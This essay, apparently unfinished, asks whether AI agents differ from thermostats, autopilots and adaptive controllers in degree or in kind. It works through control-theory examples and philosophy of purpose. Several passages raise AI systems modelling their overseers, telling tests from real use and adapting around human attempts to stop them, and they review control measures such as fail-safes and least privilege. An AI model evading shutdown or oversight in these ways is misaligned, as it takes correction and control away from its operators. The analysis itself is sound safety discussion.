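# AI and feedback controllers: a difference of degree or of kind?

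## Feedback controllers, learned agents, and what "a difference in kind" means

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Examples include thermostats, airliner autopilots and the controllers that hold temperatures, pressures and flows steady in an oil refinery. Such machines have made decisions without people for a century or more. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do so over a much wider range of matters, and researchers disagree about how far experience with feedback controllers applies to them.

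Some argue that AI is a more general version of controllers like the thermostat, so the long and mostly uneventful history of automation is evidence that AI will be manageable too. Others reply that the danger comes from properties of AI systems that no thermostat or autopilot has, so that history has little bearing on it. Both sides tend to ask whether AI differs from earlier automation "in degree" or "in kind". That combines several questions, which are easier to separate by looking at the machines themselves.

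### The feedback loop

In control engineering, the plant is what a controller acts on, such as a room, an aircraft or a refinery. A sensor measures some quantity in the plant, and the setpoint is the value the designer or operator wants that quantity to have. The error is the setpoint minus the measurement. An actuator (a valve, a heater, a rudder) turns the controller's output into a physical change. The university textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) treats this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control.

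The computation doesn't require a computer. In the centrifugal governor that helped make Watt's steam engine a success, metal balls spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls move apart and a linkage closes the throttle; when it slows, they fall back and the throttle opens. Chrysler's 1958 cruise control still used a governor to detect the car's speed.

A heated room shows how the loop works and where a simple version falls short. Say that it is 0 degrees outside, and that for every degree by which the room is warmer than the street it loses a tenth of a degree an hour. Write T for the temperature of the room and u for the heating, in degrees per hour. Then

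dT/dt = −0.1(T − 0) + u.

The setpoint is 20 degrees, and the designer makes the heating proportional to the error:

u = 0.9(20 − T).

At 10 degrees the error is 10, so the heater adds 9 degrees an hour while the room loses 1, and the temperature climbs fast. The climb slows as the error shrinks. At 18 degrees the heater adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 degrees an hour and the room loses 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, so the temperature settles two degrees short of the target. A purely proportional controller can't hold the room at 20 degrees because it produces heat only when there is an error. At 20 the error would be zero, the heater would be off, and the room would start to cool.

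Åström and Murray (2020) derive the general result in the second edition of *Feedback Systems*. The leftover error is the setpoint divided by 1 + kP, where k is the gain (here 0.9) and P is the amount by which one unit of steady input eventually shifts the plant (here 10 degrees). The error here is therefore 20/(1 + 9) = 2 degrees. Raising the gain shrinks the error but never removes it, and in most real plants too high a gain makes the system unstable. In the textbook's example, a plant with three lags in a row, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent, and the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

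The cure is a second term, which accumulates past error:

u = 0.9(20 − T) + 0.2 ∫(20 − T) dt.

While the room is below 20 degrees, the accumulated sum keeps growing and the heating increases with it, so the room cannot come to rest at 18, or even at 19.9. It can come to rest only when the sum stops changing, which requires the error to be zero. Åström and Murray point out that the proof of this result, which has been called "the magic of integral action", requires a resting point to exist but does not require the plant to be linear. If the temperature outside then falls to −10 degrees, the proportional heater lets the room sink to 17, while the heater with the accumulating term brings it back to 20 without an outdoor thermometer or any other information about the weather.

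Still, a person set the target of 20 on a dial and can read it or change it there, but the accumulating term cannot alter it.

Household thermostats are cruder than this in one way, since many only switch the heat on and off. But they can also involve a little anticipation. A good thermostat turns the heater off slightly before the temperature reaches the setpoint, because heat already on its way will keep warming the room after the boiler stops.

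Most automatic controllers in use are about as simple as the room heater. Åström and Murray cite a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 per cent of regulatory controllers used the PID algorithm. PID combines the two terms above, proportional and integral, with a derivative term that responds to how fast the error is changing. On more than a hundred boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4 per cent of the controllers had only the first two terms, which make no predictions, and 1.9 per cent used advanced control. These counts somewhat understate the role of advanced designs, because engineers stack controllers in layers, and one high-level controller may supply setpoints to many simple ones below it.

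Three later designs come closer to AI. An autopilot runs the same loop on an aircraft's attitude, heading and altitude, using the control surfaces as actuators. While running, an adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters to meet a fixed objective. A model predictive controller uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of actions, carries out the first, then plans again.

### What a trained agent is

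The AI systems at issue are trained agents. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output, such as the next word. The function has a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program sets these automatically. It feeds the network an example, scores the output, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have raised the score, adjusts them all accordingly, and repeats this a vast number of times. A language model is first scored on how well it predicts the next word of existing text. Later scores may come from people's ratings of its answers or from automatic checks, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests.

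A fairly simple program then turns the network into an agent. The network outputs a command, such as one to search the web or edit a file. The program carries out the command with the relevant tool and returns the result as new input, and the network outputs the next command. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. The loop includes sensing, computation and actuation, as it did in the room.

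The two kinds of system differ in where the target sits. The room's controller uses the number 20 in its calculation at every instant. An agent's score shapes it during training and need not appear anywhere in the system that the developer releases. That system contains the trained parameters and, with them, a learned objective, which is whatever end its behaviour in fact pursues. This objective may or may not match the score. A user's typed instruction looks rather like a setpoint and often works like one, but the network learned how to respond to instructions during training.

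### The argument from the record

Set out in premises, the case for drawing comfort from past automation runs as follows.

1. Automated decision-makers have a long record, covering a century or more and an enormous number of devices.
2. That record contains accidents, some of them deadly, but no catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.
3. AI systems belong to the same class as those decision-makers.
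4. So the prior probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is low.

A prior is the probability one assigns before looking at the details of a case. It usually comes from a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases called the reference class.

Writers on catastrophic risk have made similar arguments with wider classes. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post from the blog Bounded Regret, considers technology as a whole. It argues that people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe, as the post defines the word, so the mere presence of technology cannot raise the risk far above its historical rate. The post offers base rates as a way to find out what is actually new about the present. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a still wider class. It repeats the critics' observation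 that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but concedes that this is only a mild comfort. The comfort is very mild, since the same is true of every species now alive.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Power grids black out and aircraft crash without ending civilisation. That record justifies a low prior, but not a prior of zero, and statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the probability could still be. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So after n trials without the event, 3/n is roughly the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability per trial. The approximation is good once n is above 30. For example, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, one can be 95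 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 500.

Applied to automation, the rule can give almost any answer, because it is unclear what counts as a trial. If each year is a trial, a century without catastrophe puts the bound at 3 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over a decade. If each device is a trial and there are, say, a hundred million controllers, the bound falls to 3 in a hundred million per device. But copies of a few designs share their faults, so these controllers amount to far fewer than a hundred million independent trials. The bound on the risk from AI as a whole is also larger, since the bound per device has to be multiplied by the number of agents running.

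People's confidence in thermostats comes from knowing what they do, not from such a count. A thermostat controls a boiler and nothing else, so it has no way to end civilisation. This is a far better reason than 3/n, but it is a reason about thermostats, and premise 3 assumes without argument that something similar holds for AI.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 3, a judgement of exchangeability (that the cases are alike enough for their order and identity not to matter to a forecast). In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tested several comparisons that people have used for superhuman AI, including the impact of human intelligence and that of corporations. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, the prior for human extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) ranged from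 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Using a base rate therefore still requires a judgement about which class to choose. Most of the classes did not support better-than-even odds of doom, but Freitas Groff still concluded that they make a non-speculative case for concern.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the continuity of AI with earlier technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They decline to quantify probabilities, so they don't argue from base rates, but they do draw conclusions about risk from the classification. They argue that treating AI as normal technology rather than as something humanlike leads to fundamentally different ways of guarding against accidents, misuse and misalignment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that they infer AI's continuity with past technologies from the gradual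 arrival of its impacts. Whether or not that is fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, the inference would be a bad one, because the pace at which hospitals and firms adopt a machine depends a great deal on the adopters and is poor evidence of what the machine can do once they have it.

### Degree, kind and risk

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler worked out a vocabulary for such disputes in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about how human beings differ from other animals. He restated it some twenty years later in *Intellect*, which an online journal has since reissued (Adler, 2020). Two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it. Adler's example in *Intellect* is two airfield runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates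 don't. One such property is enough, and Adler adds that further ones make us surer of the difference without making it greater.

A difference in kind can be superficial or radical. It is superficial if it rests on a difference in degree, where some quantity varies continuously and the property appears only on one side of a critical threshold. Adler's example is ice, water and steam. One can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, yet all three are the same molecules moving more or less vigorously. A difference in kind is radical if no such threshold explains it.

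All three positions had defenders in the dispute about human beings. Darwin thought that people differ from other animals only in degree. In the lecture *Mortimer Adler lectures; Man and brute, part 1*, Adler (1966) reported that almost all palaeoanthropologists of his day took the middle position, that only humans have true language and that they have it because their brains passed a critical point in size and complexity. Adler came to believe that the difference was radical and that conceptual thought requires something immaterial.

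In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, the reissue of a lecture from August 1967, Adler (2007) accepted that a machine could refute his view that the human difference is radical. He adopted Alan Turing's conversational test. If engineers built a machine that conversed so well that an interrogator could only guess which party was the machine, Adler held, then matter could think and the human difference would be superficial. Repeated failure to build one would make the radical view more probable but would not prove it.

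Adler's reasoning applies to comparisons between machines. He considered a machine made of wires and transistors to be matter and nothing else. In *Intellect*, he wrote that he hesitated to draw any example of a radical difference from inorganic bodies or from living things below the human level, because someone would probably find an underlying difference in degree. Thermostats and neural networks both fall well within that range. If an ability such as planning appears in networks once they have enough parameters and training, that is a superficial difference in kind in Adler's sense. Defenders of AI's novelty can expect to show no more than this, but that need not trouble them.

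Taken literally, though, the scheme counts far too many differences as differences in kind. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a RAND Corporation paper on Adler's book, observed that every physical thing has at least one property that nothing else has, its exact position in space and time, so everything would differ radically in kind from everything else unless we restrict which properties count. She noted that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. A difference in kind between a language model and an autopilot is therefore easy to find, but the property has to matter to the question at hand.

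Economos also records a category that Adler kept separate, the merely apparent difference in kind, where the difference in degree is large and no intermediate cases are available. Arguments about AI can mistake this for a real difference in kind when they compare a thermostat with an agent that writes software. Adaptive and model predictive controllers lie somewhere between the two, so a fair test of any claimed difference in kind has to compare the agent with them rather than with a thermostat.

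If the test clearly shows that AI has a property that every earlier controller lacked, that answers a question about mechanism. Whether the risk differs in kind is a separate question, though people often treat an answer to one as an answer to both. A superficial difference can still matter. A hundred winters of safe crossings on a frozen lake are no evidence that it will hold a walker in July. A difference of degree can also be just as deadly as a difference in kind. A pilot with a hundred good landings on a long runway may still run off the end of a short one. Many differences in kind, meanwhile, are harmless. A thermostat with a built-in clock has something that older dial models lack altogether, but the safety record of central heating still applies to it.

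Whether we can infer from past automation to AI depends on why the record is good. Perhaps controllers have never done irreparable harm because each could move only a few valves, and because an operator who disliked the result could read the setpoint, change it or cut the power without the device resisting. A new property breaks the inference only if it removes conditions like these, however novel it is and whatever Adler would have called it. A broken inference would remove one reason for a low prior probability of harm, but it wouldn't show that AI is dangerous. The probability would have to be estimated on other grounds.

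Those who deny that the old record carries over to AI base their argument on four properties of AI systems. First, an AI system learns its objective in training rather than having it written down by a designer. Second, it plans over a world model, which means that it has enough information to predict how its environment responds to its actions and chooses among courses of action by comparing their predicted results. Third, it can model its overseers, meaning the people, organisations and programs that test, monitor or correct it or can switch it off, and it may be able to tell a test from real use. Fourth, it is general, meaning that one system performs competently across many tasks and settings without anyone rebuilding it.

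## The case that AI is a more general controller

The idea that thermostats, animals and people all lie on one scale is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". Its best-known early statement is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Wiener and Bigelow had been developing systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and had concluded that a machine could do a gunner's job only if it worked by feedback. The paper went further and sorted the behaviour of machines and living things into a single set of classes.

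### One classification for machines and animals

They looked only at what goes into a thing and what comes out of it, not at its internal construction. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but many machines do not. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands do not move towards any final condition, and a roulette wheel is designed to have no goal.

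Purposeful behaviour then divides according to whether it uses feedback. A snake strikes too fast to correct its movement by what it sees after the start, while the torpedo steers by its remaining error all the way to the target. Behaviour with feedback can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order, because it has to predict only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. On this scheme, a plain thermostat is non-predictive, like the amoeba, and a gun director that works out where a shell will meet an aeroplane makes second-order predictions, like the stone-thrower.

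The three then asked whether scientists should always study machines and organisms by the same methods. They wrote that this might depend on whether one group has a characteristic the other lacks, which is very close to what Adler later called a difference in kind. They answered that "such qualitative differences have not appeared so far." They did find differences in the narrower classes. No machine could yet write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no animal rolls on wheels. A robot built with the technology of the day might be faster and stronger than the animal it imitated, but its learning and memory would be rudimentary.

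The later history of those gaps supports the continuum view. Learning is now the usual way to build an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* that language models have made translation applications relatively trivial to develop.

The classification also led to a good hypothesis, whose origin Nahas (2025) recounts in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in living things. Wiener and Bigelow had noticed that a feedback machine can overshoot its target, correct too hard, overshoot further in the other direction and end up swinging out of control. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same, and Rosenblueth immediately thought of people with damage to the cerebellum. When they lift a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. The three men proposed that the main function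 of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Their use of a fault in machines to explain a disease in people suggests that the resemblance between machines and animals is more than superficial.

But the same paper suggests that the brain of a rat or a dog probably can't make third- or fourth-order predictions, whereas humans may be capable of quite high orders, and that this may be part of the discontinuity between people and other mammals. That would be a superficial difference in kind in Adler's sense, a visible break based on a quantity that varies by degrees. So even the founders of the continuum view allowed for the kind of break that its opponents now claim to see in AI.

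Belonging to the same class also doesn't show that two systems are alike in other ways. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature and lumps together everything without it, and that many other classifications were possible. A thermostat and an amoeba are both active, purposeful, governed by feedback and non-predictive, but we couldn't estimate how often thermostats fail by watching amoebas.

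### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions let in almost anything. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a perfectly still object counts as "behaving" if the things around it move. Nahas describes two more of his counterexamples. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January counts as pursuing a goal, because it has reached a final condition that is correlated with an event. A roulette wheel, which the 1943 paper had used as its example of purposelessness, counts as purposeful once someone adds a weight to it.

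In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener conceded Taylor's point about the wheel. According to Nahas, they revised the classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. But they still maintained that purpose has to be recognisable from the act, without any study of the structure of the thing that performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, quotes their example of a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being is driving or the car has suitable mechanical sense organs and controls.

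The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science printed the objection, the reply and a rejoinder from Taylor. In it, Taylor accepted the complaint that he had never given his own account of purpose, and he offered one based on the agent's beliefs and desires.

Two systems can behave the same way in every situation observed so far and still behave differently in a new one. In the car example, the man on the road has the same reason to run in either case, but what happens if he runs up a flight of steps depends on what is driving. A human driver may get out and follow him on foot. This matters for assessing risk because forecasts about AI are largely forecasts about new situations.

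### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

Taylor's appeal to beliefs would separate people from feedback controllers only if controllers had no beliefs. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in his 1979 paper *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that a thermostat could have three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is all right. He thought ascribing beliefs became useful with machines whose workings are too complicated or too little known for us to predict them in another way. He used the thermostat as a simple example to clarify the idea, not because anyone needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it.

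In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that the study of the mind begins with such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He thought a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats loses the distinction it was supposed to explain. In his view, we talk as if thermostats perceive things because we make them to serve our own purposes.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to remove the distinction that Searle's objection depends on. In *True Believers*, he argues that belief is real, but that what makes something a believer is that we can reliably predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. His position draws on two opposed views. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal matter about which outsiders can make educated guesses, while on the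 other it is more like having style or talent.

He then improves a thermostat step by step. The basic device has very little claim to beliefs about rooms. It would work just as well in a refrigerator with no internal change, so nothing inside it concerns rooms in particular. He then adds several ways of sensing its surroundings and several ways of acting on them. The device gains more possible states and more goals, and each addition makes it harder to move to another job. A sufficiently elaborate room thermostat would be useless in a refrigerator, because its internal states now fit rooms and little else. By then it is natural to call those states representations of the room. Further additions lead to household robots and eventually to people, and no single addition introduces representation. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a post on the blog Specter of Reason, describes this as Dennett's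 claim that there is no "magic moment" at which complex systems become real rational agents.

Dennett recommends that someone playing chess against a computer treat it as an opponent with true beliefs about the game and a wish to win. But according to the post itself, it may be more productive to think of the computer as something designed to simulate a chess player. A player who knows how a program searches may well find weaknesses that no rational opponent would have.

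Even if Dennett is right that there is no first step, the two ends of the series may still differ enormously, just as a child differs from an adult even though no one can name the day on which one becomes the other. Small steps can also have large effects. Nahas retells a 1915 thought experiment by Edwin Holt, an American philosopher and psychologist, about a swimming creature with one light-sensitive spot connected to a fin on the other side of its body. When light strikes the spot, the fin beats and the creature turns in a circle. With a second spot and fin connected the same way, the creature swims towards the light. A third reflex, sensitive to heat, lets it approach a bright, hot object without getting burnt. Each addition is only another reflex, but the second one turns a creature that circles into one that pursues a light.

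Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that, to be worth having, talk of beliefs should unify facts that lower-level explanations leave scattered. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food" does. The thermostat fails this test because a single mechanical explanation, involving a switch, covers every time it turns on the heat. Dennett's improved thermostats would meet the test better as their behaviour grew more varied. This seems to me the right sort of test.

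It puts a thermostat on one side and an agent that writes software on the other, and needs no magic moment in between.

### Swapping the wires

Two papers from researchers at the AI company DeepMind make such tests formal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's recorded behaviour: that it is a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, or that it is an agent, which pursues some goal. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each explanation, which suits the continuum view. A thermostat will usually come out as a device, because "heat on below 20 degrees" explains the record as well as any goal does and is about as simple as a rule can be.

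In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. They consider a heater that someone has altered to cool the room, and the effect on a thermostat is easy to calculate.

Take the heated room again, with a unit that can both heat and cool. Let a fixed background heater make up the steady loss to the street, so that only the deviation x = T − 20 matters:

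dx/dt = −0.1x + bu.

Here b is +1 if the unit is wired correctly and −1 if an electrician has swapped the heating and cooling wires. The proportional controller has the same gain as before, so u = −0.9x. With correct wiring, dx/dt = −x, and the deviation shrinks by almost two thirds every hour. With the wires swapped, dx/dt = +0.8x. A room that starts one degree too cold is 2.2 degrees too cold after an hour, 5 degrees after two hours and nearly 25 after four, unless the unit reaches its limit first. The accumulating term that corrected the temperature in the earlier room would make this room worse, because as the error added up it would drive the unit harder in the wrong direction.

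A person at the controls would soon notice and turn the dial the other way, but the thermostat can't, so by this definition it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater. In ordinary automation, then, engineers do the adapting.

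Some adaptive controllers take over a little of that work. Control theorists once suspected that such a controller must be told the sign of b in advance. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that it need not be, using a gain that keeps changing sign:

u = N(k)x, with dk/dt = x² and N(k) = k² cos k.

The number k grows for as long as there is any error. As it grows, the cosine swings between positive and negative, so the controller pushes one way and then the other, with increasing force. To see why this works, multiply the equation for x by x. The left side becomes the rate of change of x²/2, and since x² = dk/dt, integrating from the starting values x₀ and k₀ gives

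x²/2 = x₀²/2 − 0.1(k − k₀) + b ∫N(s) ds,

where the integral runs from k₀ to k. For large k the integral is roughly k² sin k, which takes enormous positive and negative values in turn. So if k grew for ever, the right side would sooner or later be negative, whichever sign b had. The left side is half a square and can't be. Therefore k stops growing, and because x² is the rate at which k grows, the deviation dies away. The room may have some very uncomfortable hours first.

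This controller can handle the swapped wires, but little else. If the electrician connects the unit to the room next door, b is zero and no value of k will help. A language-model agent in charge of the same unit might check its commands against the thermometer and reverse them, search the manual, or message the electrician. Seen this way, the proportional controller, the Nussbaum controller and the agent differ in degree, by how many changes to the world they can adapt to.

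Ralph Barton Perry's account of purpose also supports the continuum view. According to Nahas, Perry, a Harvard philosopher writing in 1917 and 1918, doubted that a thermostat acts for the sake of anything. He thought real purpose requires learning by trial and error, with a "higher propensity" that keeps the trials going and determines what counts as success, and "lower" ones that are the particular actions tried. The Nussbaum controller has a minimal version of both, because the squared error keeps the search going and the sign of the gain varies. If Perry's line is the important one, it falls between two kinds of feedback controller, and AI is on the same side as some equipment from the 1980s.

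But greater adaptability might make a system harder to stop. An operator can stop a thermostat by disconnecting the heater, because the thermostat can't adapt to that change. A system that adapts to a wide enough range of changes might also adapt to changes people make to stop it.

### Accidents as failures of control

The swapped wires also illustrate a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the process it controls. The model covers the state of the process, how it changes and how the controller's actions affect it. A pilot's model is a detailed mental picture, while a thermostat's may consist of one temperature reading and a built-in assumption that switching on the unit warms the room. Accidents often happen when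 the model no longer matches the process and the controller does something that would have been right if the model were accurate.

This can happen without any part breaking. In the room with the swapped wires, the sensor, the thermostat and the unit all work as specified. Older safety analyses mostly looked for component failures, so they would have found little wrong there.

Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), follows from the theory. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including managers and regulators as well as machines. They consider four ways each control action could be dangerous. The controller may fail to take the action when it is needed, or take it when it does harm. The controller may also act too early, too late or out of order, or may stop the action too soon or continue it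 too long. The analysts then look for circumstances that would lead to each of these, especially a mistaken process model.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an example that fits this analysis well, although they don't use Leveson's terms. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own validation. In use, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts, which are the first two of Leveson's four dangers. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is an excellent predictor in old records but becomes available in practice only after a doctor has made the diagnosis.

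In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He took an existing sketch of a safety case for a monitored AI agent, worked out which control actions could be unsafe, and found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. So the engineering methods carry over to AI, at least for finding hazards. But this doesn't put AI in the same reference class as earlier controllers, because engineers could apply STPA to both a toaster and a nuclear reactor, and no one would pool their accident rates.

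### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute bases a programme for managing AI on the continuum view. It calls AI normal as a description of current systems, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. It also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

The essay arranges computing methods on a "ladder of generality". Each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task, so the same effort covers more tasks. Machine learning is one rung, because the programmer collects examples instead of working out the logic of each task. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human when given little more than a description of the game and enough computing power.

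Higher rungs don't save effort everywhere, though. Self-driving cars improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's: better technology allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. This took over two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because mistakes on the road can cause serious harm and safety limited how fast driving could expand in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar gap between capability and reliability to slow down AI agents.

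Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we should worry about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence, which isn't well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. Technology has given people today vastly more power than their distant ancestors had, though their biology is much the same. The fear about AI is then that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that more power will lead to a loss of human control. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that the first step can't be prevented, so they try to ensure that very powerful systems will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but want to prevent that growth from giving AI systems more power.

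The essay proposes controlling AI with methods long used in other machines. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a set threshold. Stock markets already had some, and regulators added new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives each user or program only the access its task requires. In nuclear reactors, narrow automatic tools handle whatever needs superhuman speed while people keep overall control. The essay argues against having a person approve every decision, because that person either ends up approving everything without scrutiny or loses out to a less careful competitor. It treats deception by AI systems as another engineering problem.

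This is the most convincing part of the continuum view, because it starts from the best explanation of why thermostats are safe, which is that they can't do much. But the more general a system is, the harder it is to limit its access, because people can say less in advance about what its task will require. An engineer can specify the least access that a valve controller needs. That is much harder for an agent whose job is to fix whatever is wrong with a company's software, and much of the agent's value comes from being able to access whatever the problem turns out to involve. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the temptation to let AI systems carry out ever larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the resulting errors to discourage it.

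They also make two predictions that could count against their view if wrong. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that it will not outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think much of the remaining error in both areas is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit.

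In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This doesn't refute the prediction as written. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier study in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily, and they could say the same of this one. But the result casts doubt on the reasoning behind the prediction, which was that human persuaders are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve. If professional canvassers had been near that limit, AI could not have been nearly three times as effective. Whether AI can talk people into things that harm them is a separate question.

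The forecasting prediction can be tested more cleanly by having AI systems and trained teams forecast the same upcoming elections. Even that result would be open to some dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much allowance to make for well-known minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means being more or less confident than one's record justifies.

Critics object that the essay's framing assumes human control instead of arguing for it. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. But they give the critics some support by conceding that in chess, a person working with the machine can hardly do better than defer to it. In such a field, the person only approves the machine's choices. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks are like chess, and that organisations give a system consequential work only after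 it has proved itself on less critical work. This reply is reasonable for hospitals and airlines, where regulators can require this. It is weaker where competitors are rushing to deploy AI, and the essay excludes military AI from its analysis.

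## Objectives that are learned rather than written down

A machine can learn three different things, and some machines were learning one of them by the end of the 1950s. Learning alone therefore doesn't distinguish AI from earlier automation, although people who think the two are unlike often begin with it.

A controller's parameters are the numbers in its rule, such as the gain of 0.9 in the heated room. Its policy is the complete rule, which gives an action for every situation the controller can meet. Its objective is the goal the policy serves, such as keeping the room at 20 degrees. A thermostat that adjusts its own gain from 0.9 to 1.1 in cold weather has learned a parameter. A program that starts with no rule for running a boiler and finds one by trial and error has learned a policy, though its objective may still be a number that someone typed in. It has a learned objective only if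 training also produced the goal that its behaviour serves.

### Adaptive control and the X-15

Aircraft designers wanted adaptive controllers, which learn parameters, because no single gain suits a whole flight. The air at 230,000 feet is roughly fifteen thousand times thinner than at sea level, so a tail movement that would turn an aircraft sharply at low altitude has hardly any effect.

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew at up to Mach 6.7 and 350,000 feet. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight-control system, the Honeywell MH-96. Roughly speaking, it kept its gains as high as it could without making the aircraft oscillate, and lowered them when oscillation began.

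On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 crashed, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the trouble began with an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, which spread to the guidance and control systems. The aircraft's heading drifted and it went into a spin, at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5 according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. The Aviationist's *That Time An X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin At Mach 5* (2017) reports that Adams got out of the spin, through some mixture of skill and the aircraft's natural stability, but was then upside down in a dive at Mach 4.7. As the air thickened, the adaptive system made the aircraft oscillate, and the pitching grew until it broke up.

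Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the behaviour on a computer in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, using a full model of the aircraft's motion and a detailed model of the MH-96. A NASA report, quoted in Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, blamed "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". In other words, the controller was stable under the conditions its designers had assumed but failed outside them.

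So learning parameters is enough to make a machine dangerous. But the safety record is fairly good. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls the crash the first and only aerospace flight accident to cost the life of a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control, and NASA has since borrowed from the X-15's design for its Space Launch System. Investigators also didn't have to work out the MH-96's objective, because its designers had written down that it should steady the aircraft and follow the pilot's commands. Adaptation could change the system's gains, which were wrong in this accident, but not that objective.

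### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener, who co-wrote the 1943 classification of purposeful behaviour, thought that learning machines would raise a different problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a lecture published in *Science* that May, he argued against the common belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it.

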